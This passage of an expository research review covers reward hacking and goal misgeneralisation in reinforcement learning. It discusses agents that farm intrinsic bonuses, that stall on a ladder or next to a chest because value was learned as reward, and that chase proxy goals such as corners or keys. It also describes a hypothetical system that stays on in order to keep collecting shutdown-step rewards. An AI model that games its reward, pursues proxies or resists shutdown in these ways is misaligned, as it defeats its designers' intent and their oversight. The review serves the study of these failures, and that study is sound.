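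In the first task, an agent walks along a pavement, and an episode ends after 150 steps or when the agent leaves the safe area. There is no penalty for leaving, so ordinary training doesn't teach the agent to avoid it. In the second task, a car earns reward for covering sections of track, and touching the grass ends the episode, again without a penalty. The table shows averages over five runs. Where there was a choice of threshold, it shows results for the one with the longest survival.

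| Task | Type of training | Steps survived | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | Task reward only | 117 | 0 |
| Pavement | Earlier method with a penalty at every step | 44 | 0 |
| Pavement | Bad demonstrations | 142 | 0 |
| Driving | Task reward only | 33 | 4.7 |
| Driving | Good demonstrations | 88 | 1.4 |
| Driving | Bad demonstrations | 25 | 2.8 |

On the pavement, the bad demonstrations helped the agent survive, but it almost never reached the goal. The older method led to shorter episodes because every step brought a penalty, and ending early reduced the total. A strict threshold of 0.95 was unreliable. When agents learned from the internal reward alone, one or two of the five runs failed badly.

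In the driving task, the good demonstrations showed a car in the middle of its lane. Agents that learned from them lasted almost three times as long as ordinary agents, but earned less than a third of the task reward. Sanchez and colleagues describe this as careful driving that follows the demonstrations, but the averages would also fit a car that stays in its lane and makes little progress.

An agent maximises its total reward, so a small internal reward at every step can outweigh a larger task reward that comes rarely. Sanchez and colleagues expect the agent to favour the task reward if the two conflict, because they require the largest task reward to exceed the largest internal reward, but this requirement does not constrain the totals. The car earned an average of about 0.53 per step from the internal reward and less than 0.02 from the track. Because the internal reward is not a difference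 in potential, the car can collect it repeatedly by staying in the middle of the lane.

A demonstration also keeps its stored value even when the agent's own experience contradicts it, as Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge.

### Getting bored with a light switch

Novelty bonuses usually do fade, because an agent gradually learns what to expect. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put an agent in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks that turn music on and off. They chose changes in light and sound as "salient events", which the agent finds interesting from the start. When one occurs, the agent receives

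Bonus = *c* × (1 − *P*)

Here *c* is a constant. The agent learns a skill for producing each event, and *P* is the predicted probability that the skill will produce it, discounted more the longer the event takes.

If *c* = 1 and we ignore the effect of delay, the bonus is 1 the first time the light comes on, because *P* is 0. If *P* then moves a tenth of the way towards 1 each time, the bonus falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and is about 0.35 after ten times. Meanwhile, the agent gets better at turning on the light, until the bonus is too small to keep it doing so and it tries something else.

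The agent mastered easy events before hard ones. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is playing, and making this happen takes 14 actions from the start. An agent that can already work the light, the music and the bell can combine these skills to make the monkey cry out.

This design links novelty to the way ordinary cues gain value. The first bonus needs no past reward, but the agent uses Q-learning to pass the bonus's value back to whatever came before the light. The switch then becomes a valued cue for a reward that the agent itself produced. The agent keeps separate values for the skill of turning on the light. These exclude the bonus, so the agent can still use the skill after the bonus for the light fades.

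### The noisy television

A bonus for surprise fades only if the agent can learn to predict the event. Researchers illustrate the problem with a noisy television. Suppose each press of a remote control shows one of ten channels at random, and an agent earns a bonus of 1 minus the probability it gave to the channel that appears. An agent that knows exactly how the television works can still give each channel a probability of only 0.1, so every press earns 0.9 however long it watches. With a discount factor of 0.95, pressing forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.95) = 18, so the agent has no reason to leave for a chest worth 1.

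The playroom agent would have some protection because it predicts what a skill will eventually achieve, not just what comes next. When using a skill for finding channel seven, the agent would keep pressing until that channel appeared, so it could learn to expect success. With a discount factor of 0.99, its bonus for that channel would drop from 1 to about 0.09.

Another remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning a fall in prediction error. The first time the agent practises with the light switch, its error drops from 1 to 0.9, which earns 0.1. Once it knows the odds for the television, its error stays at 0.9 and it earns nothing. But the agent may also give up on something worth learning if it makes no progress at first. Alternatively, the agent can be curious only about things its actions affect. This rules out a television that changes by itself, but not one the agent can change with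 a remote control.

Even a bonus that fades can distract an agent for too long. In another test, Zheng and colleagues hid a goal in a set of rooms and kept it in the same place for the agent's life of 200 episodes. They compared their learned reward with two novelty bonuses, one for rarely visited places and one for prediction errors. Both bonuses encouraged exploration, but they distracted the agent after it had found the goal. The learned reward also encouraged exploration, although nobody had programmed it to reward novelty, and it stopped doing so once the agent found the goal, because earlier lives had always contained exactly one. An agent using it would probably miss a second goal if a later life contained one.

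### Telling the rewards apart

The main differences lie in what creates each reward, whether it fades and how an agent can exploit it.

| Internal reward | What creates it | Does it fade? | How an agent can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst penalty | Fitness in earlier lives | No | By drinking more than it needs, if the penalty is too large |
| Copy of a caregiver's reward | Rewards from the caregiver | Not after the caregiver leaves | By seeking states that the copy rates too highly |
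| Vicarious reward | Demonstrations marked good or bad | No | By staying where the bonus keeps coming |
| Ward's predicted reward | Rewards that followed in the past | Yes, if the real reward stops | By repeating a predicted reward, if there is no discounting |
| Bonus for surprise | Failed predictions | Only if the agent can learn to predict | By watching random events |
| Bonus for learning progress | Better predictions | Yes, when there is no more to learn | By learning easy but useless facts |

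The difference in fading suggests a way to test why an agent keeps returning to a key. Researchers could put the agent in a maze where keys open nothing, leave its internal reward on and let it keep learning. If the reward came from surprise, the agent should return less often as the key becomes familiar, whereas a fixed learned reward for keys should keep it coming back. The test works only while the policy is still being updated, since a policy that has stopped learning could go on collecting keys for either reason.

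## What goes wrong when value is mistaken for reward

People can also accidentally teach an agent to collect keys. Designers often can't write a reward function for what they want, so they show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which clip is better. They then train a network to predict the answers and use its output as the agent's reward.

### How a promise becomes a payoff

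People choose between clips partly by what they expect to happen next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) illustrates this with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes with only a scrape. Most people would probably prefer the second clip, even though the scrape brings a penalty and the first clip contains none.

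The usual way of learning from such choices, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, leaves out these expectations. It assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip:

*P*(person prefers clip 1) = σ(total reward in clip 1 − total reward in clip 2)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), so a clip whose reward is 1 higher than the other's is chosen 73% of the time. The learner searches for the reward function that makes people's actual choices most likely.

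Suppose a person watches two clips from the key maze. The figure picks up a key in one and walks past it in the other, and neither clip shows the chest. The person prefers the first clip because the key can open a chest. The learner can only attribute this preference to reward within the clips, so it assigns reward to picking up the key itself, even though the person valued the key only for opening chests.

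Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream for her health and may dislike the taste. An assistant that infers she enjoys vegetables will cook them more often, when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. They call this mistake conflating reward and value. More data won't necessarily correct it, because a model that conflates the two can predict every choice correctly and still be wrong about what people want. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent had a different problem: it went round in loops because its reward model had too little data.

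### Measuring the mixture

Marklund and colleagues consider tasks that never end and judge a policy by its average reward per step. Let ρ (rho) be the best average that any policy can achieve. Total reward would grow without limit, so they measure a state's value relative to this average:

*V*\*(*s*) = expected sum of (reward − ρ) from state *s* onwards, under the best policy

(Strictly, this is the limit of the discounted sum as the discount factor approaches 1.) A proxy reward function *r̂* conflates the true reward *r* with this value if

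*c* *r̂*(*s*) + *k* = (1 − β) *r*(*s*) + β *V*\*(*s*)

for some positive *c*, some *k*, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers *c* and *k* only change the scale and the zero point, which makes no difference to which policy is best. The weight β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the proxy treats value as if it were reward.

### An agent that stops one step short

Their main example has three states and two actions:

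| State | True reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the instrumental state with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental | −1 | Goes to the terminal state | Remains |
| Terminal | *M* | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

If *M* is 20 and ε (epsilon) is 1/100, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step, which is the best possible average. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental state and stay there, which earns −1 a step.

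Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 at the instrumental state and is correct everywhere else. Under this proxy, always moving earns an average of 21/102, or about 0.21, per step, while staying at the instrumental state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever, one step from the goal. Any proxy reward above 20/101, or about 0.2, at the instrumental state has the same effect.

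To express this in terms of β, we need the values. The instrumental state is worth about 18.6 more than the common state, because an agent there avoids an average wait of 100 steps and each step is worth 0.186. The terminal state is worth about 19.8 more than the common state. If we set the common state's value to 0, different mixtures give these proxies:

| Degree of conflation (β) | Proxy at instrumental state | Proxy at terminal state | Proxy average for always moving | Proxy average for staying at instrumental state |
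|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true reward) | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 1 (value only) | 18.6 | 19.8 | 0.38 | 18.6 |

The best policy changes at a β of about 0.06. A larger terminal reward lowers this threshold because it raises the value of the state before it. With a terminal reward of 1,000, the best policy changes at a β of about 0.011.

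### Three theorems

The first theorem generalises this calculation. For any minimum degree of conflation β₀ > 0, if β ≥ β₀, *M* is large enough and ε is small enough, then every policy that maximises the average proxy reward earns a true average reward of −1. The proof uses *M* > 9/β₀² and ε < β₀/3. For β₀ = 0.1, the proof requires *M* > 900, far more than the example needed.

The second theorem shows how conflation can arise from human choices. It assumes that people score a clip by the rewards along the way plus the value of the state where it ends:

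Score = *r*(*s*₀) + … + *r*(*s*ₜ₋₁) + *V*(*s*ₜ)

The learner wrongly assumes that they only add up rewards. Suppose that each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same state, that the comparisons link all the states together, and that there is unlimited data. Then

*r̂*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + constant

In the proof, both clips start in the same state, so that state's reward cancels. The person's choice then depends on the difference in value between the two states reached, which the learner can match only with a difference in reward between those states.

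The third theorem applies this to the three-state example. If people judge states by *V*\* and the learner makes the same mistake, the resulting agent earns −1 a step for every ε between 0 and 1, provided that

*M* > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

With ε = 1/100, the right-hand side is about 1.01, so the agent fails in almost every case where the goal is worth more than the penalty of 1 for reaching it.

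A learner could never measure a value gap of 18.6 accurately from a finite dataset, because a person would choose the common state over the instrumental one only about once in 120 million comparisons. But even an inaccurate estimate can cause the agent to get stuck. If the common state has a reward of 0, this happens as soon as the learned reward for the instrumental state exceeds about 1% of the reward for the terminal state.

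### Which tasks are vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make a task sensitive to conflation:

1. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
2. Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

They prove the result only for their example and leave a more general theorem to future work. They also say that their definition is probably too strict for real settings, since a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of *r* and *V*\*.

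The problem doesn't seem to depend on measuring average reward, because it also occurs in the key maze, which has discounting and ends when the agent opens the chest. Suppose the agent stands in front of the chest with a key in hand, where the value is 1. Each step gives a reward of 1 − β times the true reward plus β times the value of the next state. Opening the chest gives 1 − β and ends the game. Standing still gives β on every step, for a discounted total of β/(1 − 0.9) = 10β. The agent therefore never opens the chest if β is above 1/11, or about 0.09. With a discount factor of 0.99, this threshold falls to about 0.01. Unlike in the instrumental state, the agent doesn't lose anything by standing there.

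In other tasks, confusing value with reward does no harm. If a robot gets a reward of 1 per step in one corner of a grid and nothing elsewhere, and can stay in that corner, the corner has both the highest reward and the highest value. The robot will still go there if it acts on any mixture of the two.

Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist for obsessive–compulsive disorder learns its reward function from transcripts of good therapy, in which patients first resist a compulsion for a minute and later for much longer. The AI earns no more reward once a cured patient leaves, so it might keep repeating the one-minute exercise. In the second, people want a system to shut down, and its learned reward function gives reward for steps towards shutting down. The system could then earn more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. A developer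 could correct each of these errors once it appeared, but the learned reward function might then favour a different intermediate step.

### The agent at the top of the ladder

The best-known real examples are from Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then learned from a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. They became better than humans at Pong and Enduro.

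In a further test, Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. Their reward from the learned models rose while their game scores collapsed.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. The ladder has both of the properties above, since an agent can stay on the top rung as long as it likes but can't complete the level very often. In Private Eye, an agent kept walking left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him.

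It is less clear that human expectations put the reward on the ladder. In most of the experiments, a program chose between the clips by game score, without predicting what would happen after a clip ended. Ibarz and colleagues point to timing instead. The learned rewards generally matched the score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, and agents could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. A clip in which the agent scores also shows what it did just beforehand, so a reward model could easily credit those actions. Conflating value with reward would produce the agent's behaviour on the ladder, but imprecise learning could also produce it.

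The runs with human judges are better evidence that people reward the means to a goal. The judges were contractors told to consider only the outcomes visible in each clip, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where agents repeated fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Beamrider, however, agents did better with human judges than with the program, probably because the judges' preferences guided them in a useful direction.

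Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of the reward model only when it stopped receiving new comparisons. If judging continued during training, judges soon saw clips of the new behaviour and preferred better ones. This works when a judge can tell from a short clip that the agent is wasting its time. A judge who likes seeing the agent near the key might keep choosing clips of it on the ladder.

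### Learning reward and value separately

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose changing what the learner assumes about how people choose. Their learner fits two functions to the same choices: a reward *r* for each step of a clip and a value *V* for the state where the clip ends. The agent then uses *r* as its reward and ignores *V*.

Suppose a person compares two clips from the three-state example. The first goes from common to instrumental to terminal. The second starts in the instrumental state, stays there for a step and then goes to terminal. Both end in the same state, so whatever the person expects afterwards cancels out. The first clip scores 0 − 1 and the second −1 − 1, so the person should choose the first 73% of the time. From this, the learner can infer that the instrumental state's reward is 1 lower than the common state's.

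The method can work even if people's expectations are wrong. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and re-enter on the opposite side, so they thought every corner was close to the goal. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. Marklund and Van Roy also prove that if a person judges each clip by how they imagine it will continue, and what they want can be written as a reward function, then any pair of *r* and *V* that fits all of their choices gives the right *r*.

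The learner needed about 15,000 choices to reduce its typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1. This is more than twice as many as Ibarz and colleagues collected for any Atari game, even though the grid has only 25 squares. An error of 0.1 may also be too large. In the three-state example, where rewards range from −1 to 20, an error of 0.06 on the same 0-to-1 scale would be enough to raise the instrumental state's reward from −1 far enough that the agent stays there. These results also come from simulated people who chose exactly as the model assumes.

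Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state. People then expect the same future from both clips, so even a learner that assumes they only add up rewards would interpret their choices correctly. Showing whole episodes also removes the effect of expectations, because there is no future left to imagine. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete episodes in its simulated comparisons, but notes that this makes it harder to work out which steps deserve the credit.

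Others have continued to study how people choose. *SP3O* (2026) also counts the value of a clip's last state, but trains the agent without a separate reward model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to get people to choose the way the learner already assumes they do.

### When people judge decisions

Mistaking people's judgements for rewards can be harmless if those judgements reflect how good the agent's decisions were. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) assume that people comparing two clips of an agent prefer the one with less regret, meaning the one in which the agent came closer to the best it could have done. Knox and others had earlier found that regret predicted human choices better than total reward did.

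A learner that takes such choices for sums of reward learns the advantage of each action, which is the value of taking the action minus the value of the best one available:

*A*\*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − *V*\*(*s*)

Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as reward leaves the best policies unchanged, because it amounts to potential-based shaping with the true value as the potential. In the three-state example, staying in the instrumental state has an advantage of about −1.19, because the agent incurs a penalty of 1 and misses the average reward of 0.19. Moving on has an advantage of 0, so the agent keeps moving.

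The two models of human choice are more alike than this apparent conflict with the second theorem suggests. If two clips start in the same state and each action has only one possible outcome, the value of the starting state cancels out and both models predict the same choice. The difference comes partly from the learner. Marklund and colleagues' learner attaches reward to states, so it has to reward the agent for being somewhere promising. A learner that attaches reward to actions can also penalise the agent for waiting there.

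In practice, the learned advantages contain errors, and an error that shifts every step by the same amount is especially damaging. People's choices between clips of equal length can't correct it, because the shift doesn't affect how the clips compare. If every step is scored 0.01 too high, an agent without discounting can gain without limit by going in circles. When the scores are 0.01 too low, the agent can score higher by ending the episode sooner.

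Knox and colleagues compared adding up the learned advantages as rewards with choosing the action that has the highest advantage. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids. In 73 of these, the researchers correctly predicted which would do better from whether any loop had a positive total and whether the best policy ended the episode. Including steps after the end of an episode, where reward is 0, moved the zero point of the learned advantages closer to where it should be. Choosing the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem altogether because it doesn't add the advantages up.

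Some researchers argue that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT in effect treated each reply as a complete task during training. The model learned to write the reply with the highest score and never added up scores over a conversation. A score that includes how promising a reply is does little harm under this kind of training, because the model can't collect it repeatedly.

The distinction also matters within a single answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains a reward model so that its score for an unfinished answer predicts the final score, using an update much like the TD rule. The same model can then serve as a value function during language model training. This is safe if only the final score counts as reward. If developers gave the language model the predicted score as reward at every token, it could get more reward by prolonging a promising answer.

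The risk returns when agents work through many steps. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes training a model to edit videos with tools, with one reward for the result and another for the quality of its process. Late in training, the model kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the result reward fell. The paper suggests that the model may have used up its limited interactions on steps that had helped it earlier. This looks like the agent in the instrumental state, although here the reward for the means was deliberate.

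Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the decline. The model then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for a model trained only on results, so the process reward did little for the scores even when it was phased out in time. But phasing it out did lead the model to reason for longer and reflect more often than it did when the weight stayed fixed.

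## Which cues trained networks go on to pursue

Rewarding the means to a goal can produce an agent that pursues the means. An agent can also learn to pursue a cue that its reward function never rewarded, like the key-seeking agent that earned as much reward as the chest-seeking one. The cue can also be a place. If the chest is in the top right corner of every training maze, looking for chests and heading for the corner require the same moves, so both earn the same reward until someone moves the chest.

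If the agent then walks skilfully to the empty corner, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent is still competent in the new situation, but it pursues a goal that only coincided with the rewarded one in training. The corner is a proxy goal. (Reward itself also coincides with the goal in every training maze, so an agent could in principle learn to seek that instead.)

### Proxy goals

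Informal discussions of the problem go back to at least 2016. Later experiments built on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which deals with trained networks that themselves search for actions that score well on some internal objective. Programmers choose the training objective, but they can't directly set the internal one. Training selects networks by their actions, so it doesn't rule out any internal objective that leads to good actions in the training situations.

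Hubinger and colleagues give the example of two cleaning robots. The first tries to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. This cleans the floors, so it scores well, but if it could, it would scatter the dust to sweep it up again. The second tries to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust. It cleans floors because they are the easiest source of dust, and would take the soil from a potted plant if that were easier. Sweeping causes clean floors, and cleaning floors fills the vacuum cleaner. In the maze, neither the corner nor the chest causes the other, but the same walk leads to both.

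Training sometimes fails to determine whether an agent seeks what is rewarded or a cue that predicts it, even when the training data contain enough information to tell which is rewarded. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the designer rewards light. An agent that seeks light and an agent that seeks button presses will both press as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press, so its timing shows that the designer is rewarding light rather than presses. But if training only compares how well the two agents behave, the timing makes no difference, because they behave identically.

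Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training may favour proxies because they leave the agent less to work out. A child that cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much more complicated than disliking pain. An agent that pursues a proxy also needs to understand only how its actions affect the proxy, not how the proxy leads to the goal, so it may become good at pursuing proxies before it becomes good at pursuing the goal itself.

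These arguments were theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues expected the problem mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. But researchers later demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in small game-playing networks, and they did not need to show that the networks carried out any internal search.

### The coin and the keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks on video games with procedurally generated levels. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When they put it somewhere else, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

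Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level would collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the test levels but got no information about reward there.

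Variety was less effective in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Agents trained with the cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Their third game closely resembles the key maze. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and fetching them delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already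 held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it came across keys more often than it opened chests. A value estimate could easily contain the same mistake. In training, each new key let the agent open another chest, so the estimate never had to account for how many chests were left.

### Training where the agent does worst

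Moving the coin in some levels works if someone already suspects that the agent is ignoring it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a method that automatically looks for levels where an agent can lose true reward by pursuing the proxy goal, such as a maze with the cheese away from the corner. They call these levels "distinguishing".

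Ordinary training maximises average return over all levels. Suppose the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of levels are distinguishing. An agent that fails all of them loses at most 0.01 of average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may well produce such an agent.

The alternative is to train the agent to minimise its largest regret:

Regret = best possible return in the level − the agent's return in the level

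A second program, the adversary, chooses the levels in which the agent's regret is highest. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but high regret when it is elsewhere. The adversary therefore keeps choosing mazes of the second kind until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return is within ε of the best for any mix of the levels the adversary can choose from.

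This assumes an ideal adversary. In the experiments, one adversary drew levels from the ordinary training mix and stored those with the highest regret so that the agent would practise on them again. A more flexible adversary also made small random changes to stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could create new distinguishing levels only from existing ones, not from ordinary levels.

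The adversaries also need a value for the best possible return. The researchers either calculated it exactly, by solving each maze, or used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

The experiments used three mazes, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the training mix. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first maze and on a dish in the second. In the third, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

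Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing in the corner and key mazes, and 1% in the dish maze. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% in the corner maze. The more flexible adversary, when given exact regrets, performed well in all three mazes even with 0.001%.

In most real tasks, nobody can calculate regret exactly. With estimated regrets, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training in the key maze. This could happen because the estimates were too low. Suppose an agent that collects keys has never opened more than one of a level's three chests, and opens 0.9 on average. If each chest is worth 1, ignoring discounting, its true regret is 3 − 0.9 = 2.1. An estimate based on the agent's best result so far is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the adversary passes over a level that the agent badly needs to practise.

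The weaker methods also failed when distinguishing levels were very rare, because an adversary can't repeat a level it has never encountered. The flexible adversary could succeed even if the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, when the researchers allowed changes that created them. But all these methods need a reward function that is correct in unusual levels, which a designer may not have thought about carefully.

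### Preferences of 298 agents

These experiments show that an agent may pursue a proxy, but they don't help much in predicting which one. Brown and Young (2026) studied this question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using coloured shapes in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Each training goal was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 on every other step. Each episode used a new maze, with the agent and the goal placed at random.

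Twelve agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and 96 trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on a second goal for another 3 million. Another 190 agents trained with a second object in the maze that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They included green objects and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes with each pair.

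Nothing in training required an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects to be consistent. To find out whether they were, Brown and Young gave every object an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have:

*P*(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

An object with a score 200 points higher than another's should win about 76% of the time. The researchers fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of these remaining pairs, so an agent's choices were fairly consistent with one another. Because the scores came from the agent's own choices, this result doesn't show that anyone could predict those choices from its training.

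On average, shape affected the agents' preferences more than colour did, but not for every combination. An agent trained on a red cross mainly preferred crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly preferred red things. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too.

Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young attribute their result to a known preference for shape in networks that process images, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues' agent also learned from images. The outcome probably depends on which colours and shapes are competing. As *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out,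 choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer meant the goal to be a line, which the reward never specified.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned a weaker preference for the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. In such cases, reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences considerably.

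### A conditioning rule for goals

The weak preference for crosses resembles the way a familiar tone blocks learning about a light. Brown and Young's model works much like Rescorla and Wagner's rule, which partly inspired it.

The model describes an agent with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million. For each stage of training, it adjusts these numbers in the direction that would earn more reward, as though they were the whole policy. Brown and Young call the method latent policy gradients, "latent" because nobody observes the ten numbers directly.

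In a simplified version, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training on an object raises this sum to a fixed target:

Change in a feature's value = (its strength / total strength of the object's features) × (target − object's current value)

As in Rescorla and Wagner's rule, the features share a single error. The strengths describe how readily the network learns about each feature. In the fitted model they were about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 8.9 for crosses, and the target was about 1.43. If all values start at 0, the simplified rule gives:

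| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

After the first stage, red is already worth 0.80, so the red cross is only 0.63 short of the target. Red and the cross share this increase, and the cross gains less than half the value it would have gained alone. The diamond keeps its value because it never appears in the second stage, so the agent cannot learn that diamonds no longer earn anything, unlike a rat that keeps seeing a light without food. If a diamond appeared without a reward, the model would normally lower its value.

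In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. For example, training on crosses makes rings less attractive. The model has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all 298 agents, and it predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the pairs used to fit them. It did almost as well on agents that Brown and Young had left out of the fitting. When they ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the model was right 79% of the time.

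A version of the model that used only the last goal was right in 77% of pairs on the first measure, so earlier training matters too. But a version that left out the order of the goals was right in 87%, almost as often as the full model. Order can make a large difference to some agents, but it explains little of the variation overall.

Brown and Young trained only one network for each combination of goals and settings, all with the same design and learning method. Another network might learn more readily about colour. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This assumption fits red crosses better than it fits most things people might want an agent to pursue.

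### A language model and a useless key

Language models know something about keys before anyone puts them in a maze. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether this affects how they move. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, a map made of letters and symbols and asked it to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. It chose one move at a time, in about 100 runs of each kind of grid:

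| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door, key needed | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | – |

In the grid with a key but no door, about 97% of the model's moves were the best available. Of the rest, 75% took it towards the key. A wrong move will often bring the model closer to the key by chance, so the 75% is hard to interpret without a comparison. The two-route grid gives clearer evidence. A model with no preference between the routes would pick up the key about half the time, but this one picked it up 67.3% of the time. Its success rate fell from 75.5% to 71.4%, which could easily be chance.

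Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in games, and sometimes acted on this association instead of the task. It could have learned the association in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Langosco and colleagues' agent had not been trained on text about keys, and pursued them because collecting them had led to rewards for opening chests.

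The prompt may also have contributed. Even in grids without a door, it included an explanation that keys open doors and an instruction to fetch the key first if a door blocked the way. Researchers could separate these influences by varying the object's name and the explanation independently. If the model were drawn to a "key" with no explanation, the association would probably have come from training. If it were drawn just as strongly to a "blicket" described in the prompt as able to open doors, the explanation would be enough to produce the attraction.

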